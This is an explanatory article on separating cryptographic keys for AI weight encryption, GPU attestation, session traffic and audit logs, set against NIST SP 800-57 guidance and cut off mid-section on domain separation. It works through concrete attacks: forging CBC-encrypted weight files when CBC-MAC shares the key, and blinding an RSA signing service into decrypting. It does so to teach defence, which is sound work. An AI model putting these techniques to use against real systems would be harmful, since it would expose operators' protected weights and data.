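# Key separation and key reuse for the cryptographic keys that protect AI model weights, compute attestations and audit logs

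## What keys surround a deployed AI model, and what does it mean to separate them?

Key separation means using each cryptographic key for only one purpose. Key reuse means using one key across several purposes, algorithms, data sets, parties or devices. AI developers often have to choose between the two, because a large model in commercial service depends on many keys at once. Some keys keep the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) secret. Others sign statements about the hardware and software running the model, or protect the records of who used it and how.

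A key is a string of bits, usually random. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), the draft of a new edition of the US standards institute's guide NIST SP 800-57, defines a key as something that only allows an entity that has it to reproduce, reverse or verify a cryptographic operation. The algorithms are public, so their security depends on the keys.

For example, a developer might have a model of one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, for a total of 2 terabytes (TB) of weights. This size is realistic, since *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025), a design guide for running models on other people's machines, puts the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. The developer rents servers from a cloud provider, each with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, the processors that do the model's arithmetic. *Benchmarking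 Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports 183 GB of usable memory per B200, or 1,464 GB per server. The weights therefore need two servers, with 125 GB on each of the sixteen GPUs. The developer wants to use these servers while preventing the provider's staff, or an intruder in the provider's network, from copying the weights.

### From storage to the GPU

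The weights are first stored in the provider's cloud storage, which the developer does not trust, so the developer encrypts them before uploading. It uses symmetric encryption, in which the same key turns readable data into ciphertext and back. The usual algorithm is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), and the key, here the weight-encryption key, is 256 random bits. AES processes data in 16-byte blocks, so the weights amount to 125 billion blocks. A mode of operation is the rule for applying AES across all the blocks.

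Encryption hides the weights but does not by itself stop anyone from altering the ciphertext. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs*, a 2026 design for running models on small devices, explains that an attacker who flips bits in the ciphertext and watches how the model's outputs change might eventually obtain the weights themselves. A message authentication code (MAC) makes such changes detectable. It is a short value computed from the data and a secret key, and anyone with the same key can recompute it to check the data. Authenticated encryption encrypts the data and computes a MAC in one operation under one key, and decryption fails if the MAC does not match. AES-GCM is a common form, and the developer in the example uses it for the weights.

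Anyone who can check a MAC can also produce one. A digital signature avoids this problem by using a pair of keys. The owner signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which cannot be used to sign. For large data, the owner signs a hash, which is a short, fixed-length fingerprint computed without a key. Finding two inputs with the same hash is infeasible.

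Suppose the developer splits the weights into 400 files of 5 GB each. In the model-signing format of OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, the developer hashes each file, lists the hashes, and signs the whole list once with a weight-signing key. NVIDIA signs each model version in its own catalogue this way. If someone obtained the weight-encryption key and used it to encrypt altered weights, they would decrypt without error even under authenticated encryption, but they would fail the signature check.

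The weight-encryption key must also be stored safely. Developers commonly encrypt it with a key-wrapping key, which encrypts only other keys. A key-management service holds the key-wrapping key and uses it to unwrap the weight-encryption key, while developers can keep the wrapped key in ordinary storage beside the encrypted weights. Replacing the key-wrapping key then means re-encrypting this model's 32-byte weight-encryption key instead of its 2 TB of weights.

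At some point a server has to decrypt the weights, because GPUs can only compute on unencrypted numbers. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, written for customers of the AI company's hosted models, explains that disk encryption protects data at rest and network encryption protects data in transit, but data in use is traditionally unencrypted in memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects data in use. It is a part of a processor whose memory the hardware shields from the machine's operator and operating system. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes an arrangement in which the cloud provider can still start, monitor and restart the workload but cannot read the model.

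The developer cannot tell remotely whether a server has such an environment or falsely reports one, so the hardware provides an attestation, a signed statement of its identity and the software it is running. A GPU's attestation relies on two keys. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the process for NVIDIA's H100, which is one generation older than the B200, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into each chip during manufacture, and only a dedicated security processor on the chip can use it. When the GPU starts, it derives an attestation key from a secret in the chip and measurements of its firmware. The device identity key then signs a certificate stating that the public attestation key belongs to this GPU.

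The attestation key then signs the report, which on the H100 contains 64 measurements, each including a hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the verifier first issues a nonce, a value that must not repeat under the same key, and the hardware binds its evidence to that nonce so that nobody can replay an old report. The server's CPU supplies its own signed statement about the CPU-side software.

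The developer, or a contractor acting for it, runs the service that checks these statements; NVIDIA's *Primary Roles* assigns the job to the model provider. If the attestation meets the policy, the key-management service sends the weight-encryption key to the TEE on the CPU. The TEE can then decrypt the weights, but they still have to travel to the GPUs over PCIe, the server's internal connection, which an attacker who controls the machine could tap. So the CPU encrypts them again under session keys, which last for one connection. Asad and Grunseid measured this encrypted path at about 10 GB per second for each GPU, so a GPU's 125 GB share of the weights would take about 12 seconds.

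<br>

Session keys come from a key derivation function (KDF), which computes several keys from one secret, using a different label for each. Someone who learns one derived key cannot feasibly work out the others from it. Gu and colleagues found that on the H100, the CPU and GPU agree on one master secret and derive 44 keys from it: six for the processor that manages the GPU, six for the security processor, and 32 for the eight engines that copy bulk data. Each copy engine has four keys, because user programs and the operating system's kernel each have a separate key for each direction of transfer. Sixteen GPUs using this scheme would need 704 session keys.

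These operations produce events that should be logged, especially each release of the weight-encryption key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise developers to log every use of the key-management service to decrypt weights, so that they can trace illicit use. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* has the key-release service send its attestation logs to a security monitoring system. A log is useful as evidence only if an intruder cannot edit it without detection, so the developer needs a log-authentication key to sign the entries or compute MACs on them.

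A real deployment has more kinds of keys than the seven in the table. Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management*, for instance, describes customers encrypting their requests to a public key whose private half exists only inside an attested TEE. The seven kinds are enough to show what separation involves.

### What a thief gains from each key

| Key | What it does | Who holds it | What a thief gains |
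|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-encryption key | Encrypts and authenticates the weights | The developer's key service, in wrapped form; approved TEEs while they load the model | The secret weights, given a copy of the ciphertext |
| Key-wrapping key | Encrypts weight-encryption keys | The key-management service | Every wrapped key within reach, and the weights behind each |
| Weight-signing key | Signs the list of file hashes | The developer's release team | The power to pass off altered weights as genuine |
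| Device identity key | Identifies a chip and certifies its attestation key | One GPU | False claims about hardware, under attestation keys of the thief's own making |
| Attestation key | Signs reports on firmware and configuration | One GPU | False claims about what that GPU is running |
| Session keys | Protect traffic between CPU and GPU | The CPU's TEE and one GPU, for one session | Weights and user data captured on that connection |
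| Log-authentication key | Signs log entries or computes their MACs | The logging system; with MACs, also whoever checks the log | Rewritten history |

Barker and Barker note that a stolen encryption key exposes past and future data encrypted under it, whereas a stolen signing key casts doubt on everything it has signed. The developer can replace a stolen signing key and sign the genuine weights again, but cannot make 2 TB of stolen weights secret again.

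Stealing one key can also let a thief obtain another. A thief with a working attestation key could send a false report to the key-management service and, if the rest of the evidence passed, receive the weight-encryption key. The weight-encryption key does not help a thief forge an attestation, provided the two keys are unrelated. Separation limits the direct damage from a theft to one row of the table, but it cannot stop one service from depending on another.

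### Five kinds of reuse

Reusing a key is tempting because every additional key is another one to store, back up and eventually replace. Reuse takes five forms, and a single case can involve several of them.

The most familiar kind of key reuse is using one key for several purposes. If the developer computes the MACs on its audit log with the weight-encryption key, an outside auditor would need that key to check the log and could then also decrypt the weights. NIST's rule that a key should serve only one purpose does allow authenticated encryption, which hides and authenticates data under one key, because it is a single process designed to do both.

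A key can also have one purpose but be used with several algorithms or modes. To keep the weights secret, the developer might use the same key to encrypt the servers' copy with AES-GCM and an archive copy with an older mode. But a proof that one mode is secure normally assumes that its key isn't used elsewhere, which isn't true here.

A developer may also reuse a key across data sets or model versions. If the developer fine-tunes the model and encrypts version 2 under the same key as version 1, any server that obtained the key for version 1 can also decrypt version 2, regardless of version 2's release policy. *Tessera* (2026), a design for protecting weights on edge devices, avoids this by having the developer generate a random 256-bit key for each model. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* likewise treats a change of model key as a change to the key's identifier or release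 policy, and has the model provider retire old keys.

Some reuse across parties or devices is unavoidable. Both servers in the example load the same encrypted files, so both need the same weight-encryption key. If the developer later rents from a second cloud provider, it can encrypt a separate copy under a new key. Otherwise, a key stolen at one provider would also decrypt the files at the other, and the developer could not tell from the key where the leak occurred. Sharing an attestation key would be a mistake even between neighbouring GPUs, because if all sixteen signed with the same key, nobody could tell from a signature which one had produced a report.

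Finally, a key can outlive its cryptoperiod, the time during which it is authorised for use. Barker and Barker suggest one to three years for a private signature key. Suppose the developer allots two years to its log-signing key but is still using it in year five, when an intruder steals it. The intruder can now forge entries for any of the five years. Had the developer destroyed the key on time and replaced it, an intruder who stole the new key could not have forged entries for the first two years. The weight-encryption key has a different schedule because the developer must keep it for as long as the stored weights need decrypting. Barker and Barker recommend limiting how much data such a key encrypts.

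## What does NIST's rule of one purpose per key require?

Official guidance deals most directly with the first form of reuse, one key serving several purposes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers it in SP 800-57 Part 1, its general guide to key management. The current edition is Revision 5, by Elaine Barker (May 2020). Its rule on key usage begins, "In general, a single key shall be used for only one purpose". Barker's examples of purposes are encryption, integrity authentication (checking that nobody has changed the data), key wrapping, random bit generation and digital signatures.

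All five examples are cryptographic operations, so it isn't entirely clear whether one key may perform the same operation for two parts of a business. Suppose the developer signs both its list of weight-file hashes and its audit log with the same private key. The five examples would allow this, since both uses are digital signatures. In a later passage on stolen keys, however, Barker notes that a theft does less damage when separate keys serve "different applications as well as different cryptographic mechanisms". If the rule also covers different applications, the weights and the log need separate keys. Separate keys are also more prudent here, because the release team and the logging system would both need access to a shared key, and an intruder in either could forge the other's signatures.

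### Three reasons for the rule

Barker's first reason is that using one key in two different cryptographic processes may weaken one or both of them. Depending on the algorithms, some combinations are harmless and others are disastrous, but Barker gives no example of either.

The next reason is that a key with fewer uses exposes less when someone steals it. Barker applies the same idea to data, and suggests designing systems so that the loss of one key compromises as little information as possible, for instance by using each key for the data of only one person or a small group.

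Separate keys limit damage only if the systems that check them enforce the separation. In 2023 a hacking group known as Storm-0558 obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign access tokens for consumer accounts. An access token is a signed statement that lets its holder into a service. Business accounts had their own signing keys, so the stolen key should have been useless against them. But because of a validation failure, Microsoft's systems accepted business tokens forged with the consumer key, according to Biometric Update's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*. The intruders used the forged tokens to read US government email. They took more than 60,000 emails from one agency, according to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026).

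Finally, two uses of a key can require different lifetimes. Barker's example is a key pair that its owner uses for both digital signatures and key transport. In the 2025 draft of Revision 6, Barker and Barker specify that the pair is for RSA, a public-key algorithm that can do both. In key transport, a sender chooses a symmetric key, encrypts it with the recipient's public key and sends it, and the recipient decrypts it with the private key.

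A private key applies protection in signing but removes it in key transport, so the two uses can require different key lifetimes. Barker requires the owner to destroy a private signature key when its cryptoperiod ends, so that nobody can steal it afterwards. A private key-transport key has to last as long as anyone needs the protected data, so the owner may need to keep it much longer to decrypt keys that other people encrypted years before.

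Suppose the developer creates one RSA key pair in January 2027 and uses it for two years. It signs lists of weight files with the private key, and a partner uses the public key to encrypt the data archive keys it sends to the developer. In January 2029 the developer should destroy the private key, because its time as a signature key is over. But the developer needs the archives until 2034, and destroying the private key locks it out of them unless it first re-encrypts every archive key under a new pair. If it keeps the private key, a thief who steals it in 2033 can sign altered weights and date the signature to 2028. With separate pairs for signing and key transport, the developer could destroy the private signing key in 2029 and keep the private transport key until 2034.

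Barker describes a partial remedy for the forged date. A timestamping system can attach an unforgeable time to each signed message, so anyone checking a signature can reject it if it was made after the key expired. Trust in the signature then depends on trust in the timestamp.

This example will become rarer as organisations stop using RSA, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* reports that NIST will deprecate RSA after 2030 and disallow it after 2035. Among NIST's replacements, ML-KEM establishes keys, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA sign. An ML-KEM key pair cannot sign, so nobody can use it for both purposes. Using one symmetric key for two purposes can still create conflicting lifetimes. If the developer computed its log's MACs with the weight-encryption key, it would have to keep that key for as long as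 anyone needed to check the log, even after withdrawing the model and deleting the weights.

### What the rule permits

The rule allows a single cryptographic operation to provide several kinds of protection, as AES-GCM does for the weights. If the developer instead encrypted the weights with an older mode and then computed a separate MAC over the result, those would be two operations and should use two keys. A digital signature shows both that the data is unchanged and who signed it, and the developer does not need a separate key for each.

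Deriving keys counts as a separate purpose. NIST calls a key used only to derive other keys a key-derivation key, or master key, and Barker allows the derived keys to have different purposes. An H100 and its CPU derive their 44 session keys from a master secret that plays much the same role. Also encrypting data directly with such a key would give it a second purpose.

The rule has one true exception, which concerns certificates. A certification authority (CA) is an organisation that signs certificates stating who owns a public key. Before issuing one, it needs proof that the applicant has the matching private key, because otherwise it could certify the key in the wrong person's name. In the draft of Revision 6, Barker and Barker describe a test for each kind of key. The owner of a signature key signs something the CA has sent, and the owner of a key-transport key decrypts something the CA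 has encrypted.

Both editions also let the owner of a long-term key-transport key sign the certificate request with that key, although its purpose is to decrypt other keys. The same exception covers a key-agreement key, which two parties use to compute a shared secret without sending it. The exception applies only to the first certificate for a key, and only if the owner generated the key as NIST's signature standard, FIPS 186, specifies. Barker and Barker call this "not the preferred method" and add that the key "shall not" sign anything after the CA has issued the certificate.

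The exception does little harm when judged by Barker's reasons for the rule. The key makes one signature before it enters service, so an attacker has very little material to work with. The CA checks that signature straight away, so the owner has no conflicting reasons to destroy the key and to keep it.

### From "shall" to "should"

In the draft of Revision 6, which NIST published on 5 December 2025, Barker and Barker kept the three reasons almost unchanged, apart from naming RSA in the example of conflicting lifetimes. But they changed the rule to say that a single key "should" have only one purpose.

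In both editions, "shall" marks a requirement that an organisation must meet to claim conformance with the guide. "Should" marks an important recommendation, with a warning that ignoring it could have undesirable results. A developer that used one key both to encrypt its weights and to compute its log's MACs could not claim conformance under Revision 5, but could under the draft if it met all the other requirements, although it would be acting against NIST's advice.

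Barker and Barker give no reason for the change. Their change log has 28 entries, including some for the neighbouring sections on key types and cryptoperiods, but none for the section on key usage. They may have meant to relax the rule, perhaps to allow uses of a key that researchers have shown to be safe, or they may only have been changing the style. The same passage used to say that an owner "shall" destroy a private signature key. In the draft it says that the key "needs to be destroyed", but a few pages later the draft still uses "shall" for the same duty.

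The softer wording has a limited practical effect because more specific prohibitions remain. The ban on signing with a key-transport key after certification is still a "shall not", and it rules out the RSA key pair in the draft's example. The softer wording matters most for combinations that have no specific rule, such as using one key to encrypt weights and authenticate logs.

Revision 6 does not appear to be final. NIST accepted comments on the draft until 5 February 2026. The security firm Encryption Consulting still described it as unfinished in *What Is Key Management and Why Does It Matter?*, a guide that was online in September 2026, and told readers to follow Revision 5. Revision 6 appears to be taking longer than Revision 5, which went from draft to publication in seven months, between October 2019 and May 2020, according to the dates in NIST's *Key Management* news list.

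Neither version of the rule binds a private AI developer. Revision 5 applies to US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive but unclassified information. It does not apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for them expressly approve, so a model on a classified military network would come under other rules. Companies may follow the guide voluntarily. A customer could also require it by contract, and the developer's obligations would then depend on whether the contract named Revision 5 or the latest edition.

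### Which NIST key types fit the developer's keys?

Revision 5 divides keys into 19 types and suggests a cryptoperiod for each. No type's name refers to model weights or attestations, so a developer has to match each key to a type by what the key does.

The section of the Revision 6 draft that defines key types has 27 entries, more than Revision 5 had, and many are for new quantum-resistant algorithms. It omits the symmetric data-encryption key, which was the sixth type in Revision 5 and is the type that matters most here. This looks like an editing mistake, because Barker and Barker list 29 types in the draft's tables of cryptoperiods and protection requirements. The two extra types are data-encryption keys, one for data in transit and one for data at rest.

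NIST splits a symmetric key's cryptoperiod into two parts. During the originator-usage period, the owner may encrypt data or compute MACs with the key. During the recipient-usage period, which can last longer, people may decrypt the data or check the MACs. The table matches each key in the running example to the nearest NIST type.

| Key | Nearest NIST type | Suggested cryptoperiod in Revision 5 | Change in the draft of Revision 6 |
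|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-encryption key | Symmetric data-encryption key | Encrypt for up to 2 years; decrypt for up to 3 years more | Limit the amount of data encrypted; decrypt for as long as the data must stay available or secret |
| Key-wrapping key | Symmetric key-wrapping key | Wrap for up to 2 years; unwrap for up to 3 years more | For stored keys, limit the number wrapped; unwrap for as long as anyone needs them |
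| Weight-signing key | Private signature key | 1 to 3 years, then destroy | None |
| Device identity key | Private signature key | 1 to 3 years, then destroy | None |
| Attestation key | Private authentication key or private signature key | 1 to 2 years, or 1 to 3 years | None |
| Session keys | Symmetric data-encryption key | About a day or a week for large volumes of data | None for data in transit |
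| Log-authentication key, if it computes MACs | Symmetric authentication key | Compute MACs for up to 2 years; check them for up to 3 years more | None |
| Log-authentication key, if it signs | Private signature key | 1 to 3 years, then destroy | None |

The rules for the weight-encryption key change most. Under Revision 5, the developer could decrypt with the same key for at most five years, and would then have to re-encrypt any weights it still needed. In the draft, Barker and Barker replace the time limit on encryption with a limit on the amount of data, and they suggest that one key might encrypt no more than a single file or disk sector. With one key per file, the 400 weight files would need 400 keys of 32 bytes each, or 12.8 kilobytes in total. Someone who stole one key could decrypt 5 GB, or 0.25% of the weights.

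The benefit would be smaller than that figure suggests. A pair of servers that runs the whole model needs all 400 keys, so an intruder who reaches the keys inside those servers, or who steals the key-wrapping key, can get all of them together. Separate keys for each file help mainly when a single key leaks, for example through a faulty backup. Modes of operation also have their own limits on how much data to encrypt under one key, and the international standard ISO/IEC 10116 specifies several of these modes.

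The draft also restricts who may receive the weight-encryption key. An organisation "shall not" distribute a key used only to protect stored data, except for backup or to authorised parties that may need the data. Releasing the key to an approved TEE fits the second exception, but sending it to an auditor who only wants to check the log would not.

Attestation keys are harder to classify. A private authentication key proves its owner's identity at the start of a session, or when the owner asks for permission to do something. A GPU uses its attestation key this way when it signs a fresh nonce to obtain the weight-encryption key. Nobody needs to check that signature again after the request is granted or refused, so the private and public keys can expire together. But if the developer stores the attestation report to show an auditor years later what the GPU was running, the attestation key is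 acting more like a private signature key, and the public key has to remain available for as long as someone may need to verify the report.

The log-authentication key can be either a signature key or a MAC key. With signatures, the developer can destroy the private key after one to three years and let auditors use the public key for several more. A MAC key that checks old entries can also forge them, so the risk of forgery lasts throughout the extra three years of checking. If the developer must keep a log for more than five years, the log will outlast the suggested period for a MAC key.

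Session keys have the shortest lives. NIST suggests a lifetime of a day or a week for keys that encrypt large volumes quickly, which include those protecting the link between a CPU and a GPU. At the 10 GB per second that Asad and Grunseid measured, a link in constant use would carry 864 TB in a day.

### How firm are the cryptoperiods?

Barker and Barker call their figures order-of-magnitude guidelines. The figures depend more on how well an organisation controls access to its keys than on the strength of the algorithms. For example, NIST might suggest one year instead of two mainly because an intruder is more likely to get a key within two years than within one. How many copies of a key exist and how many machines share it also matter, so a developer has reason to be cautious about sending a weight-encryption key to many servers.

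Shorter periods are usually safer, but where staff distribute keys by hand, each change is another chance to make a mistake. In such cases, Barker advises that a few well-controlled changes may be better than many careless ones. Replacing the keys to a very large database can also be expensive, because it means decrypting and re-encrypting all the data.

If someone steals a key, its cryptoperiod ends at once. Barker requires the owner to stop protecting new data with it, although the owner may sometimes keep using it to decrypt old data under controlled conditions. Replacing the key only partly protects model weights, because a thief can still use the stolen key to decrypt any ciphertext already copied.

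NIST's latest advice for some signing keys is much stricter than one to three years. In September 2026, NIST and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, finished a report on protecting access tokens, partly in response to attacks like the one on Microsoft. According to Biometric Update, the report recommends using a token-signing key for no more than 90 days in high-impact federal systems, where a breach would do the most harm. For other systems, it recommends less than a year. It also gives some high-level advice on access by AI agents. The recommendations are voluntary unless a policy or agreement makes them mandatory.

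An attestation works much like an access token, since the key-management service releases the weight-encryption key when it receives a valid one. A developer following the stricter advice could replace its own weight-signing and log-signing keys every 90 days, but not the device identity keys in its sixteen GPUs, because NVIDIA burned those into the chips.

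## Why can sharing a key between two uses break both, and when is sharing safe?

NIST warns that using one key for two cryptographic processes can damage security, and sometimes the protection fails completely. When one pair of standard methods shares a key, someone who doesn't know the key can rewrite nearly all of an encrypted file and still pass the check meant to detect changes. However, cryptographers have proved that some keys can safely be used for two purposes.

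### One key for encrypting and checking the weights

Suppose the developer in the running example protects each 5 GB weight file with two older methods instead of AES-GCM. It encrypts the file in cipher block chaining (CBC) mode, where each block's encryption depends on the block before it. It also computes a MAC over the unencrypted weights with CBC-MAC, which does the same chaining but keeps only the final block, called the tag. When each method has its own key, CBC hides a file's contents, and CBC-MAC detects changes to files of one fixed length. The developer uses the same key for both so that it has one less key to store.

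E(K, X) denotes the AES encryption of a 16-byte block X under key K, and D(K, X) denotes the decryption of X under the same key. The symbol ⊕ means exclusive or, which compares two blocks bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Applying ⊕ with the same block twice restores the original.

The file consists of plaintext blocks P₁ to Pₙ, where n is 312.5 million. CBC begins with a starting value C₀, which need not be secret, and computes each ciphertext block in turn:

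Cᵢ = E(K, Pᵢ ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁)

A server holding the key reverses this:

Pᵢ = D(K, Cᵢ) ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁

CBC-MAC begins with a starting value T₀ and computes:

Tᵢ = E(K, Pᵢ ⊕ Tᵢ₋₁)

The tag is Tₙ. If both calculations use the same key and T₀ equals C₀, then every Tᵢ equals Cᵢ, so the tag is a copy of the last ciphertext block.

Now suppose an intruder in the cloud provider's storage replaces any of the blocks C₁ to Cₙ₋₁ with blocks of their own, written C′₁ to C′ₙ₋₁, and leaves Cₙ and the tag alone. The server decrypts the first block to P′₁ = D(K, C′₁) ⊕ C₀. It then computes the MAC over what it has decrypted:

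T′₁ = E(K, P′₁ ⊕ C₀) = E(K, D(K, C′₁)) = C′₁

The MAC calculation re-encrypts exactly what the server has just decrypted, so it reproduces the intruder's block and every block after it. The last result is Cₙ, which matches the tag, so the server accepts the file. The intruder can also change the last block by replacing the tag with the new last block.

The intruder can make targeted changes to the weights. In the usual two-byte number formats, each 16-byte block holds eight weights, and the top bit of each weight is its sign. Flipping one bit of a ciphertext block turns the eight weights in that block into random numbers but flips only the corresponding bit in the next block. The intruder can therefore reverse the sign of any weight outside the first block, though this scrambles the eight weights in the preceding block. The intruder can also copy a long run of ciphertext elsewhere in the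 file, where the weights decrypt correctly except in the first block of the run and the block just after the run. The server can detect these changes with the signed list of file hashes, but only if it checks the list before loading the model.

Two independent keys stop the attack. If the developer encrypts with K₁ and computes the MAC with K₂, the server's first step becomes:

T′₁ = E(K₂, P′₁ ⊕ C₀) = E(K₂, D(K₁, C′₁))

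Encryption under K₂ does not undo decryption under K₁, so the intruder cannot predict the result or any later one. The chance that the final value matches the tag is negligible.

Even with separate keys, an intruder can change the eight weights in the first block undetected if the MAC still uses C₀ as its starting value. When the intruder flips a bit of C₀, decryption flips the same bit of P₁. The two flips cancel in P₁ ⊕ C₀, so the tag still matches. The developer can prevent this by fixing the MAC's starting value at zero.

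Changing the order of the steps does not help while the key is shared. Suppose the developer appends the tag to the plaintext and encrypts the two together. The tag equals Cₙ, so its encryption is E(K, Cₙ ⊕ Cₙ), which is E(K, 0). Every file encrypted under that key then ends in the same block, whatever weights it contains.

Sharing can also destroy secrecy. Cryptographers usually recommend encrypting first and then computing the MAC over the ciphertext, which is secure with independent keys. *Introduction to Modern Cryptography, Exercise # 5* (University of Amsterdam, 2011) has students derive an example of what can go wrong when both steps use one key. In a simple case, the sender joins an 8-byte message m to 8 random bytes r and encrypts the result with AES to get C = E(K, m‖r), where ‖ means joining end to end. The sender then computes the MAC tag by applying AES decryption to C. This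 is a reasonable MAC for a single block, because without the key the output of AES decryption is as unpredictable as that of encryption. But with a shared key the tag is D(K, E(K, m‖r)), which equals m‖r, so the sender transmits the message in readable form alongside the ciphertext.

### Making an RSA signing service decrypt

Public-key algorithms can fail in a similar way. An RSA public key consists of a large number N and an exponent e, and the private key is another exponent d. The owner chooses them so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d, keeping only the remainder after division by N each time, gives back the original number. In the simplest form of RSA, without padding:

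- a sender encrypts m as c = mᵉ mod N
- the owner decrypts c as cᵈ mod N
- the owner signs m as s = mᵈ mod N
- anyone can check the signature by testing whether sᵉ mod N equals m.

In unpadded RSA, decrypting and signing are the same calculation. Suppose a partner encrypts an archive key with the developer's RSA public key, and the developer's release team signs lists of weight files with the matching private key. An attacker who intercepts the encrypted archive key and can submit items for signature can submit that ciphertext, and the signature that comes back is the archive key.

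The release team cannot stop this attack by refusing to sign numbers that match ciphertexts it has received, because the attacker can disguise c. The attacker picks a random number r and submits c·rᵉ mod N. The signature is m·r mod N, because the exponent d undoes the exponent e on r as well. The attacker then divides by r to obtain m.

For example, if N = 3233, e = 17 and d = 2753, the message 65 encrypts to 2790. The attacker picks r = 2 and computes 2¹⁷ mod 3233, which is 1752. The attacker then submits 2790 × 1752 mod 3233, which is 3017, to the signing service. The service returns 130, which the attacker divides by 2 to recover 65.

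The attack also works in reverse. Someone who can have numbers decrypted can submit an unencrypted message m and receive mᵈ mod N, which is a valid signature on m.

Practical systems do not use RSA like this. They hash a message before signing it and add padding, which is extra data in a set format, so an attacker cannot get a signature on a number of their choice. Sharing a key pair can still cause security problems with some standard padding, as Paterson, Schuldt and colleagues warned in *On the Joint Security of Encryption and Signature, Revisited* (2011). The payment cards discussed later in this section are an example.

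### Answers that a security proof did not allow for

To prove that a scheme is secure, cryptographers first define what an attacker may do. For a signature scheme, the attacker can usually request signatures on any messages, and wins by producing a valid signature on a new message. For encryption, the attacker can request the decryption of any ciphertext except one, and wins by learning something about the message inside that one. Cryptographers call the imaginary service that answers these requests an oracle. The proof then shows that any attacker who wins could also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

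Such a proof covers only the requests in its definition. *Securely Combining Public-Key Cryptosystems* (Haber and Pinkas, 2001) points out that most proofs assume no other application uses the key. If one does, an attacker may be able to get answers from it that the proof assumed nobody could get.

Both failures happen because one use of the key reveals values that the other use needs to keep secret. CBC-MAC is secure only if the intermediate values T₁ to Tₙ₋₁ stay hidden, but CBC encryption under the same key publishes all of them as ciphertext. RSA encryption is secure only if outsiders cannot learn cᵈ mod N for a ciphertext c, but a service that signs without padding calculates it on request.

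Paterson and colleagues showed that two secure schemes can be completely insecure together. They started with a secure signature scheme and a secure encryption scheme. They altered signing so that every signature includes the private decryption key, and altered decryption so that a malformed ciphertext returns the private signing key. Each altered scheme is still secure alone, because the key it leaks has no use there. When the two are used together, one signature reveals the decryption key, and decrypting one malformed ciphertext reveals the signing key. The example is artificial, but it means that a developer cannot establish that a shared key is safe by examining its two uses separately.

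### How can anyone prove that sharing is safe?

Haber and Pinkas began the formal study of this question. In their definition, someone attacking a signature scheme can also have ciphertexts decrypted with the related key, and someone attacking an encryption scheme can also have messages signed. Sharing is safe for a scheme if this extra access increases the attacker's chance of success by at most a negligible amount. Proving that two schemes can safely share a key therefore requires a proof for each scheme.

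One way to prove that sharing is safe is to replace the extra oracle with a simulator, a program that gives the same answers without knowing the shared private key. If such a program exists, the attacker could run it themselves, so access to the real oracle gives them nothing new and the original security proof still applies.

It may seem impossible to decrypt messages without the private key, but Haber and Pinkas showed how a simulator can do it for an encryption scheme by Cramer and Shoup. The scheme uses a mathematical group in which it is infeasible to find z from g₁ and g₁ᶻ. The private key includes z, and the public key includes g₁, a second base g₂, and h = g₁ᶻ. A signature scheme, such as Schnorr's, uses the same z as its private key. To encrypt m, the sender picks a random r and sends:

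u₁ = g₁ʳ, u₂ = g₂ʳ, w = hʳ·m

along with a check value. The owner first uses the check value to reject badly formed ciphertexts. The owner then computes u₁ᶻ, which equals hʳ, and divides w by it to get m.

The simulator does not know z, but it can set up the rest of the encryption key itself, and it chooses g₂ so that h = g₂ˣ for some x it knows. It can then compute hʳ as u₂ˣ and decrypt without z. It can also perform the check, because the check's secrets are separate from the signing key. Someone trying to forge signatures therefore gains nothing from having messages decrypted.

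For another group of encryption schemes, the simulator relies on what the attacker must already know. One example is OAEP+, which pads a message before applying RSA or a similar function. In practice, nobody can produce a ciphertext that passes its checks without first putting the message through the scheme's hash functions. Decrypting that ciphertext therefore tells the attacker nothing new, and a simulator that records the attacker's inputs to those functions can look up the message.

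The OAEP+ proof uses the random-oracle model, which treats a hash function's outputs as completely random. Real hash functions only approximate this, so some cryptographers prefer proofs that don't rely on it, called standard-model proofs. Haber and Pinkas also used the random-oracle model for Schnorr signatures and for PSS, a padding method for RSA signatures. Their results allow one RSA key pair to be used for both OAEP+ encryption and PSS signatures, if the hash functions behave ideally and the two schemes' uses of them do not overlap. Sharing a key pair between encryption and signatures without padding is what allowed 2790 to be decrypted.

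These proofs needed no mathematical assumptions beyond those the separate schemes already required. Even so, Haber and Pinkas advised designers to prefer independent keys, and to share a key only when they have a proof, rather than a plausible argument, that the particular combination is secure. They found no general rule for telling which schemes can share a key, and they did not cover practical matters such as conflicting key lifetimes.

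In their standard-model examples, the two schemes shared only part of a key. Paterson and colleagues went further and designed schemes in which one key pair serves both uses, with proofs in the standard model. They compared these with key separation, which means generating two key pairs and storing them side by side. A shared design is worth having only if it improves on key separation in some way, such as by having smaller keys.

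Their most efficient scheme has a public key of 1,280 bits and signatures of 768 bits, and encryption adds 512 bits to a message. These sizes are for the 128-bit security level, at which an attack should take about 2¹²⁸ steps. The proof relies on newer and less familiar assumptions about groups with an operation called a pairing. Two ordinary elliptic-curve public keys, one for signing and one for key agreement, take 256 bits each, or 512 bits in total, though the usual proofs for those rely on idealised hash functions.

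Sharing a key mainly helps small devices. Paterson and colleagues mention savings in key storage, certificates and code, which can be critical on a cheap smart card. A developer storing 2 TB of weights is not short of space. Haber and Pinkas give a reason that fits a large organisation better. If a system already has signing keys and certificates for everyone, adding encryption under the same keys changes fewer parts of it.

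### Domain separation

Paterson and colleagues also gave a more general construction that depends on domain separation, which means marking inputs so that a message made for one use can never be valid in another. The construction starts from identity-based encryption, in which any string can act as a public key and the owner of a master key can compute the matching private key.

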